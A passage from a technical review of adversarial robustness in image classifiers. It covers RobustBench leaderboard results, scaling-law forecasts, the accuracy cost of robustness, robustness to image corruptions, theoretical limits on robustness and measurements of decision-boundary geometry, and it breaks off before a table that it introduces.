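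The leaderboard also has a column for the best known robust accuracy, which includes results from stronger attacks, and ranking by it changes which model comes first. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, takes an adversarially trained network and removes small deviations of its internal features from their averages. Under AutoAttack it raised the best CIFAR-10 model to 75.28%, the highest figure on the site. A later attack combined Auto-PGD with the kind of smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used on shattered gradients. RobustBench now lists MeanSparse at 73.10%, below the network it was meant to improve.

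The same thing happened to two other versions of MeanSparse:

| Underlying model | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model (2024) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Earlier CIFAR-10 model (2023) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Best CIFAR-100 model (2023) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

An older method, which added a neural ordinary differential equation layer, followed the same pattern. It appeared to raise a model's robust accuracy from 66.56% to 71.28%, but adversarial examples made for the original model brought it down to 64.20%. The leaderboard's large gains from adversarial training look reliable, since many people have attacked those models. A gain of a point or two from a new component is much less reliable until someone has designed an attack for that component.

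### Where the gains came from

The table tracks the record on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, using the best known robust accuracy from RobustBench. A few of the models used a slightly smaller limit of 0.031.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | A loss that balances clean and robust accuracy | 84.92% | 53.08% |
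| 2019 | Additional unlabelled pictures | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network, also with additional pictures | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | A revised architecture | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network WideResNet-70-16 appears on the leaderboard with several training sets, which gives a rough idea of how much the data contributed. In 2020 it reached 57.14% without additional images and 65.87% with them. In 2023 it reached 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images. The training recipe also changed in those years, so the data may not account for all of the 13.5-point gain, which is close to half the total rise since 2018. Most of the other half came before 2021, from larger networks and better training.

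None of these changes replaced adversarial training with projected gradient descent. When Croce and colleagues reviewed the leaderboard, its best entries still used variants of this method, improved by extra data, early stopping and averaging the weights over the course of training. The 2024 leader also trains on adversarial examples, computed with ten gradient steps.

On ImageNet, the usual limit on per-pixel changes is 4/255. The highest AutoAttack accuracy on the leaderboard is 62.12%, for a MeanSparse model with 78.80% clean accuracy. This figure is probably too high, given how much stronger attacks lowered MeanSparse's accuracy on smaller images. A larger model does better, and here too the gain came from scale. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that this model, trained on the roughly one billion web images in DataComp-1B, beat the previous record for per-pixel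 changes by 11.4 points. If that record was the 59.56% that then led the leaderboard, the new one is about 71%.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved simply because nobody had trained a large enough network on enough data. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures. They also varied the quality of the pictures, measured by how closely their statistics matched those of real ones. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test pictures:

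$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E',$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grows. $E'$ is what remains however large both become. Better synthetic pictures lower $E'$ and also change $B'$, which sets how much loss more data can remove. The fitted formula also predicted results on two sets of synthetic pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues had kept out of the fitting.

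The formula implies that network size and the amount of training data should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million weights using the same amount of computation. It reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million weights. Using more computation, over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, they trained the 73.71% model that still leads the leaderboard.

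Further scaling looks much less promising, because the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, up to a billion times as many as Bartoldson and colleagues used for their best model. They estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

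This forecast is a long extrapolation. The plateau depends on a fitted constant, and all the networks came from one family, trained with one recipe on one dataset. A second formula with a different shape gave similar results, which supports the forecast a little, but both formulas were fitted to the same kind of network. The forecast is good evidence that making progress by scaling up the current recipe would take a great deal of compute, but weak evidence about what a different method could achieve. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient training and better architectures.

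### Pictures whose true label has changed

To find out why there might be a plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled the attacked versions. The three people then labelled the originals. Everyone rated their confidence in each label as high or low.

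The people were about 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted plateau. GPT-4 would score 85.31% on the same assumption.

The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers identified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 pictures, 727 were invalid. In some of these, the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong label, because the attack had drawn something that looked like another class. If people now see a horse as a deer, the picture is not an adversarial example in the ordinary sense. The 8/255 limit was supposed to prevent such cases.

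Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that invalid pictures explain the plateau, which is plausible but not settled. There were few labellers, and three of them knew what the study was about. More importantly, the attack made these pictures to fool one particular network. An attack on a more robust network would produce different pictures, perhaps with more changed labels, so the close match between 90.46% and the fitted plateau could be partly luck.

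Even if the explanation is right, it accounts for only a small part of the current shortfall. Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The other 1,902 errors, 72% of the total, are on pictures that the labellers could still recognise by the study's rule. Judging by its clean accuracy, the model already misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 pictures before any attack, but that still leaves well over a thousand real failures in a test set of 10,000.

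*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises the same limit for a different reason. It argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong because simple detectors catch almost all of AutoAttack's pictures. But AutoAttack, unlike Carlini and Wagner's successful attacks, does not try to avoid detectors. The result therefore gives reason to doubt that AutoAttack's pictures resemble those of a careful attacker, but it is weak evidence that a detector would stop one.

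The highest CIFAR-10 score on the leaderboard has not risen since 2024, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no models on it from after that year. Researchers may have run out of feasible improvements, or fewer of them may be submitting models to a benchmark of small images, but the leaderboard alone isn't enough to tell which.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving an undefended network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 models in four parts of the leaderboard, subtracting the accuracy of an undefended reference model from each robust model's clean accuracy. He used several references, including the best undefended model on record and an undefended network with the same architecture.

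The second comparison is more informative about adversarial training, because the best undefended model often has a newer design. Many architectures popular in robustness research have no published undefended accuracy, so Bunzel used a substitute for 94 of the 184 models matched by architecture, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place of the much larger WideResNet-70-16. The substitutes are all in the three CIFAR groups, and the last column below leaves them out and gives the number of exact matches in brackets. All gaps are averages in percentage points.

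| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best undefended model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) |

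The substitutes matter most on CIFAR-100, where only ten models have an exact match. The difference between −17.47 and −13.96 may be due as much to which ten models these are as to any error in the substitutes. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable of the four.

The choice of undefended reference model also affects the measured gap. Bunzel uses a figure from the literature, 96.0%, for an undefended WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists its own undefended copy at 94.78%. This 1.22-point difference is large when the best robust models are only a few points behind. The averages also include many old models. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best undefended model. The gap is 21.21 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

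The loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness is shrinking, though it remains large on datasets with many classes. Some of the best trade-offs come from combining a robust network with an ordinary one. Two such combinations on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have clean accuracy of about 95.2%, with robust accuracy of 68.06% and 69.71%. Their clean accuracy is more than one percentage point higher than the 2024 leader's, but their robust accuracy is four to six points lower.

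### Robustness to other perturbations

A model that scores well against one kind of change may do poorly against others. A model trained to withstand small changes spread over the whole picture has not been trained on attacks that change a few pixels a lot, rotate the picture or shift its colours. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between different norms for ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard. This figure warrants some caution because the paper's list of those models gives a much larger network's score, 64.58%, for one small network. MultiRobustBench, a 2023 leaderboard that tests each model against many kinds of attack, also found that robustness transfers poorly from one kind to another.

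Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varies widely between classes. The "deer" class did especially badly under attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but not under attacks that limit the straight-line length of the whole change. The differences between classes tended to be smaller in more robust models. Robust models were also generally worse than ordinary ones at recognising when a picture belongs to none of the known classes.

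Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training examples in the directions that the training attacks explore. It does not guarantee the same in the many other directions in which an image of 3,072 numbers can change.

### Corruptions

Adversarial training helps on average on CIFAR-10-C, the small-picture counterpart of ImageNet-C, as the link between errors in random noise and distance to the boundary might suggest. But it fails severely on some corruptions. Croce and colleagues report that on 1,000 pictures with the heaviest fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%.

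*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Dong Yin and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation. A picture combines fine detail, which changes quickly from pixel to pixel (high frequencies), with broad variation in brightness (low frequencies). Random noise mostly disturbs the fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mostly disturb the broad variation. Yin and colleagues found that both adversarial training and training with added noise improve accuracy on high-frequency corruptions and reduce it on low-frequency ones. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail depends more on the broad variation, which fog obscures.

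Training on altered pictures, known as data augmentation, has improved results on ImageNet-C. The usual score divides a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averages the results, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. A table at OpenCodePapers, *domain generalization on imagenet c*, lists 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50 and 69.3 for one trained on ImageNet pictures redrawn in the styles of paintings. But Eric Mintun and colleagues found in 2021 that augmentation helps mainly on corruptions that resemble the alterations used in training, so a better score can reflect that resemblance.

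This has made it hard to keep a corruption test useful. In 2022 Croce and colleagues added ImageNet-3DCC to their leaderboard, partly because existing models might have overfitted to ImageNet-C. ImageNet-3DCC has 12 corruptions, several of which use the geometry of the scene, so that fog, for instance, can thicken with distance. Large training sets from the web create a further problem because they already contain many blurred and heavily compressed pictures. LAION-C, a 2025 test, therefore uses six artificial distortions that such sets are unlikely to contain. The test was difficult for many current models, but the best models matched or beat the best human participants.

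Corruption robustness has improved along with the general ability of vision models, because a model trained on enough varied pictures can still classify images correctly after many accidental changes. There is no comparable result for adversarial examples, because an attacker chooses changes deliberately. Far larger training sets have reduced the success of attacks but have not come close to stopping them.

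### Slow progress, not a standstill

Progress on defences has been limited in the sense that it has been slow, narrow and resource-intensive. Between 2018 and 2024, the best CIFAR-10 model's error under attack fell from 56% to 26%, while its clean accuracy rose. This is a large improvement on a test that nearly every other defence failed. Most of the gain came early, with robust accuracy rising by about 22 points up to the end of 2020 and by about 8 over the next four years.

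The remaining error is also more serious than it looks when defending against an attacker. AutoAttack still makes the best model misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. If successes are independent, an attacker who can choose among ten such pictures has roughly a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. Even this result comes from favourable conditions, with tiny pictures, only ten classes, and the one kind of change that the model trained for.

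Neither the original method nor the later advances required a description of the decision regions. This counts against the strong claim that ignorance of the regions has blocked progress. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that researchers have had to move the boundary by brute force because they don't know what about it needs to change, and that the next improvement made this way will take far more resources than the last.

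## Mathematical results on the limits of robustness

Several theorems suggest that adversarial examples may be hard to remove even for someone who fully knew every decision region. Some imply that if a classifier makes even a few errors, nearly every input is close to one it misclassifies. Others imply that making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy or requires more training data or computing time. Each theorem rests on assumptions about the data or the classifier, and real images mostly do not satisfy them.

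### Errors in high dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) chose a task simple enough to analyse fully in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). The classifier has to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions is on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. An ordinary network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search found no errors in networks trained on the same task in fewer than 100 dimensions.

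The explanation is concentration of measure: in high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere lies close to any set that takes up a fixed share of it. The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so in $n$ dimensions a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 for $n = 500$. Each coordinate is close to normally distributed with that standard deviation. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps these errors furthest from everything else is a single round cap, made up of all points whose first coordinate exceeds some height $h$. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations up:

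$$h = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.99)}{\sqrt{500}} \approx \frac{2.33}{22.4} \approx 0.10.$$

A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is about 0.10 from the cap. By comparison, two random points are about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, because their directions are nearly perpendicular. Any other arrangement of the errors would put them closer to the points on average. The argument uses only the size of the error set, so knowing its exact shape would not help.

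Reducing the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. At one error in a million, the distance is still only 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained three architectures, the largest with 29 million weights, and in all three the errors were about as far away as the error rate allowed. The bound does not apply when the error rate is exactly zero, which is attainable on this task. A network built from squared inputs learned a perfect boundary from an unlimited supply of training points. With a million points, most of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were wrong, although its error rate was far too low to measure by sampling.

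### From spheres to images

Images are not spread evenly over a sphere. MNIST digits, for example, vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in others, so errors could lie far out along one of the long directions. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The error rate alone therefore does not explain why MNIST networks have errors so close to the data.

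Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for the cube of all possible pictures. It covers every classifier, including a perfect one. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let $U$ be the highest density that the class's pictures reach anywhere, where an even spread over the cube has density 1. A random picture from the class is then either misclassified or within straight-line distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

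$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If images are spread evenly through the cube and ε = 1, this comes to 99.3%. For comparison, the cube's diagonal is 55 for CIFAR-10 images. But the result depends heavily on $U$. If each of the 3,072 values stays within half of its range, the density is $2^{3072}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26. Neighbouring pixels in real images also tend to have similar values, which concentrates the images further. The theorem is weaker still under the per-pixel limit that most evaluations use.

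Shafahi and colleagues also asked whether the number of pixels itself affects robustness. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to the image's length as a vector. The larger digits are therefore no harder to defend in principle. Ordinary networks were still easier to fool on them, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to training. Even with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks for enlarged digits of almost the same dimension, so image complexity seems to matter more than pixel count. They call the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", ill-posed because the limit depends on the dataset, the attacker and the measure of distance.

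*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which high-resolution photographs were shrunk to a series of smaller sizes to change the number of pixels but keep the content. As resolution rose, the volume that each class occupies shrank exponentially. This makes $U$ grow exponentially, so the concentration theorems no longer give a conclusion. Pal and colleagues had earlier proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised in this way, though localisation alone is not enough. Attacks still became easier at higher resolution, on both ordinary and robustness-enhanced networks.

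Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks are the cause. The enlarged digits suggest that it is the networks, since the data imposed no extra limit in that case. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning, is similarly cautious about the theory, treating the sphere bound as a warning about geometry rather than proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

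### Errors in noise

One version of the theorem needs no assumption about images. Anyone who adds Gaussian noise to a picture knows the distribution of the noisy copies exactly, because they chose it. Ford and colleagues applied concentration of measure to these copies. If a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of them, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

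$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This holds for any classifier. It is the same expression that gives the distance from a clean picture to a flat boundary. A flat boundary is also the best case for the noisy copies, since no other error set of the same probability stays further from them. At σ = 0.1, raising the median distance from 0.23 to 0.5 would require cutting the error rate from 1% to below 3 in 10 million.

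Ford and colleagues measured five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, which came close to this bound. Given the networks' error rates on noisy images, their decision boundaries could hardly be further from those images. Adversarial training increased the distance on CIFAR-10 mainly by reducing errors on noisy images.

When the boundary is curved, the formula gives only an estimate for a clean picture. In one example, an ImageNet network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda for a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. A typical noisy copy is 31.4 away from the clean picture, but the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at the poodle label found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The formula was close for most test pictures, so the panda may be unusual, but it clearly can't be relied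 on as a guarantee for a single picture.

Reducing errors on noisy pictures is itself difficult. A CIFAR-10 network trained on pictures with noise at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of the noisy training pictures correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. Measuring accuracy on noisy pictures is also an easy way to check new defences. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that Athalye and colleagues had already broken, and none improved this accuracy.

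### Accuracy against robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and the shift is 0.03. Each one is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can reverse these shifts, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change is too small to flip the strong feature, whose sign still gives the correct label 95% of the time.

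A cleverer classifier does not escape. In 5% of natural cases the strong feature contradicts the weak ones, and a classifier with 99% accuracy must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases. After the attack, the weak features contradict the strong one in 95% of cases, and these inputs look exactly like the natural contradictions. The classifier follows the weak features again and is now wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

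$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack.

The theorem assumes that the classes overlap and that the attacker is strong enough to reverse the weak features. Under these assumptions, more training data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because the conflict is part of the task. Robust models on the leaderboard do have lower clean accuracy than standard models, which is consistent with the theorem but could also be due to a training method that generalises badly.

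### Data and computing time

Robustness may also require more examples than accuracy does. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied two classes that form round Gaussian clouds with opposite centres, with the spread set so that a single labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy. The number of examples needed to withstand a change of up to $\varepsilon$ in each of $d$ coordinates grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, and no learning algorithm can do much better. A single example gives only a rough estimate of the direction from one cloud to the other. The errors in this estimate mostly cancel across coordinates on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

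The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, much as most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Rounding each coordinate back to one of these values removes the need for extra examples, which may be why MNIST is comparatively easy to defend. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network fitted the training pictures even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test pictures was 47%. Real images don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so the $\sqrt{d}$ factor doesn't predict how much extra data they need. The general idea that robustness requires more data has held up well, though, since additional pictures later produced much of the improvement on the leaderboard.

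Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, argue that computing time is a more likely obstacle than data. They prove that if a robust classifier exists within a limited family of candidates, the number of examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of the family's size, but the search may take exponentially long. They then construct a task that a simple linear rule solves when there is no attacker. Relatively few examples determine a robust solution to this task, but any learner that relies on statistical averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs an exponential number of queries to find it.

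*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, a 2018 follow-up by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, gives a simpler example of the obstacle. One class consists of random bit strings and the other of strings from a pseudo-random generator. Anyone with the generator's secret key can separate the classes efficiently, and a classifier that tolerates very large changes exists. A learner without the key could not do better than chance without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption. Adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes ordinary classification trivial, but robust classification remains hard because an attacker can overwrite that coordinate.

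These constructions prove that robust learning can be intractable even where ordinary learning is easy. However, the tasks were designed to make robust learning hard, and nobody has shown that image recognition resembles them.

### The space around the training examples

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) starts from the common assumption that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so they lie on a thin sheet in a space with many more dimensions. The codimension is the number of dimensions of the space minus that of the sheet. A robust classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the sheet, a region that extends in every dimension of the space. Adversarial training trains the classifier only on points in a ball around each training example.

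The balls cover very little of that region. Suppose the examples lie on a regular grid on a flat two-dimensional sheet in 3,072 dimensions, and the grid is just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound, the balls fill at most π/3,072 of the surrounding region, or about 0.1%. For a ten-dimensional sheet, they fill at most about 4 parts in a trillion.

This limit applies to one way of training and assumes that the classifier may behave arbitrarily outside the balls, whereas real networks generalise to some extent between training examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also analyse a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. In their construction, it needs exponentially fewer examples because its decision regions extend away from the sheet into the space that the balls miss. This supports the idea that the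 shape of a classifier's decision regions affects how much data it needs to be robust.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the best boundary for one kind of change can be a poor one for another. With spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the best boundary against straight-line changes is the sphere halfway between them, 0.15 from each. The best boundary against per-coordinate changes passes within 0.033 of the inner sphere, and this distance shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. A network could learn that boundary perfectly and still be easy to fool with a short straight-line change. This may be why a network that Mądry and colleagues trained against per-pixel changes fell to 35% accuracy under a straight-line attack. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell expect such conflicts to be common in real data. Their theorem rules out a boundary that is optimal for both kinds of change,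 but one that is good enough for both may still exist.

### The distance between real classes

The main reply to these pessimistic results is *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which measured the distance between the closest pair of pictures with different labels in each of four datasets. Distance here means the largest difference in any one pixel value, as in the usual threat model.

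| Dataset | Closest training pictures of different classes | Closest test and training pictures of different classes | Usual limit ε | Smaller distance as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

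Yang and colleagues excluded a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every dataset, the remaining images from different classes are more than 2ε apart.

If all classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that is also robust to changes smaller than $r$. It gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. A picture starts at least $2r$ from every other class, so after a change smaller than $r$ it is still more than $r$ from those classes and less than $r$ from its own, and its label stays the same. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, over three times the usual limit on the size of changes. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task overlap, so their trade-off between accuracy and robustness does not apply to data separated like this.

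The table makes the reply look stronger than it is. By this measure, two pictures are far apart if even one pixel differs enough, so the separation condition is easy to satisfy. The classifier in the proof also needs the complete set of pictures in each class, which nobody has. A new picture of a dog can be far from every training cat and even further from every training dog. The proof shows that a robust classifier exists, but it gives no practical way to learn one.

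Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that generalisation is a large part of the difficulty. Under a ten-step attack, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of training pictures correctly but only 43.5% of test pictures. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the robust accuracy of their best method from 48.6% to 52.3%.

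The pictures with changed labels in Bartoldson and colleagues' study suggest a limit that the table does not show, because Yang and colleagues compared only pictures already in the datasets. A classifier that agreed with people about the changed pictures would lose some robust accuracy, however well anyone understood its decision regions. This loss is small compared with the current error, but it is better evidence of a limit on real images than any of the theorems.

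A second reply comes from human vision, which Bubeck and colleagues cite as evidence that robust classifiers exist, since people seem to have low error rates and are not fooled by the usual perturbations. Human vision also suggests that such a classifier can run on a physical system of reasonable size, but not that a network can learn one from labelled pictures. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to networks because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so people have not faced a white-box attack.

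### Limits that come from the network

Researchers have recently looked for the cause in the networks themselves. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies convolutional networks, the standard design that applies the same small filters across a whole picture. The networks have random weights and two possible labels. For any input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step flips the label with probability at least 95%. The required step does not grow with the number of pixels $d$, while the length of a typical picture grows as $\sqrt{d}$.

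The proof shows that the network's score is no larger than some constant, that its gradient is no smaller than another constant, and that the gradient hardly changes within reach of the step. The score therefore moves towards zero at a nearly steady rate and crosses it. This extends Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation to a non-linear network, at least before training. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits on their widths and a smooth activation function, which excludes the widely used ReLU. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) had already proved, without restricting the widths, that adversarial examples exist, but with longer perturbations and no method for finding them.

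Real images satisfy the assumptions about the input, but the assumption of random weights describes an untrained network. Vardi and colleagues and Melamed and colleagues proved that adversarial examples exist in certain trained networks, but only ones with two layers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation based on the network, which is that the sets of inputs it labels confidently have high dimension.

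If Daniely and Mehalel's result describes practical networks at the start of training, the networks' decision boundaries begin close to every picture, and training has to move them away. No one has yet proved how far training on real images can move them.

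## Measurements of the boundary close to real images

The decision boundary of an ordinary trained network passes very close to almost every picture, in dozens of perpendicular directions. Near a picture, the boundary is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Researchers measured this mostly on small pictures, and the results are evidence against some early ideas about where adversarial examples lie.

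Nobody can view the whole boundary directly, so one shortcut is to project the images onto a plane and colour the plane by class. Paiton and colleagues point out that a projection distorts distances, can put distant points on top of each other, and is irreversible. A two-dimensional slice preserves distances but leaves out nearly every direction.

### Pockets or broad regions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) proposed that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely hits. One of their small MNIST networks misclassified only 5% of digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, but tailored changes about a fifth of that size made it misclassify every time. They suggested that the pockets might be like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line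 but have zero probability of being drawn at random.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, define a classifier that errs only on rational numbers. It would pass every random test, yet have errors arbitrarily close to every input. They ask how training could produce such a strange classifier. Ordinary networks can't behave exactly this way, because a small ball of further errors surrounds each error, but it remained possible that their errors formed many tiny, separate pockets.

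Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples lie in broad, continuous regions. If a network is close to linear, any large enough change to the input that points roughly along the gradient of the loss will cause an error. They moved a handwritten 4 along the fast gradient sign direction and found that the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of step sizes. They also noted that different models often misread the same adversarial example in the same way. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got one wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. We would not expect this agreement if the errors came from pockets produced by the quirks of each network.

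Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added random noise to pictures and recorded the labels. If an adversarial picture sits in a thin pocket, its labels under noise should be erratic. Paiton and colleagues cite this work as support for the view that adversarial pictures occupy large regions.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) estimates how many dimensions these regions have by finding many perpendicular directions that each lead to an error. Paiton and colleagues found a flaw in this method. After choosing the directions, it clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, which changes the angles between them. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, the second already fully white, and the perpendicular changes are (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2). Clipping turns the first change into (0.2, 0) because the second pixel cannot become whiter,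 and the angle between the changes falls from 90° to 45°. When Paiton and colleagues checked the method on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular.

### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues build the pixel range into the search instead of clipping afterwards. For a picture $x$, they look for the shortest change that makes the network err, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then for the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. At step $m$ the program minimises

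$$\frac{1}{L(x+\delta_m)} + \lambda\,\|\delta_m\|,$$

where $L$ is the loss and λ is a weight that the program tunes as it runs. The network must mislabel $x+\delta_m$, every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, and $\delta_m$ must be perpendicular to all the earlier changes. The search stopped at 50 directions because of the computing cost. To see what happens between these directions, the team drew 100 random mixtures of them and located the boundary along each one.

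The measurements used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, all of which the networks classified correctly. The main comparison was between two copies of ResNet-50, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained adversarially with a perturbation size of 0.5. Much of the work was repeated on a pair of larger networks, both WideResNet-70-16.

For the first ten directions, the paper reports accuracy at fixed perturbation lengths. Dividing by clean accuracy turns this into the number of pictures, out of 100, whose boundary lies within that distance:

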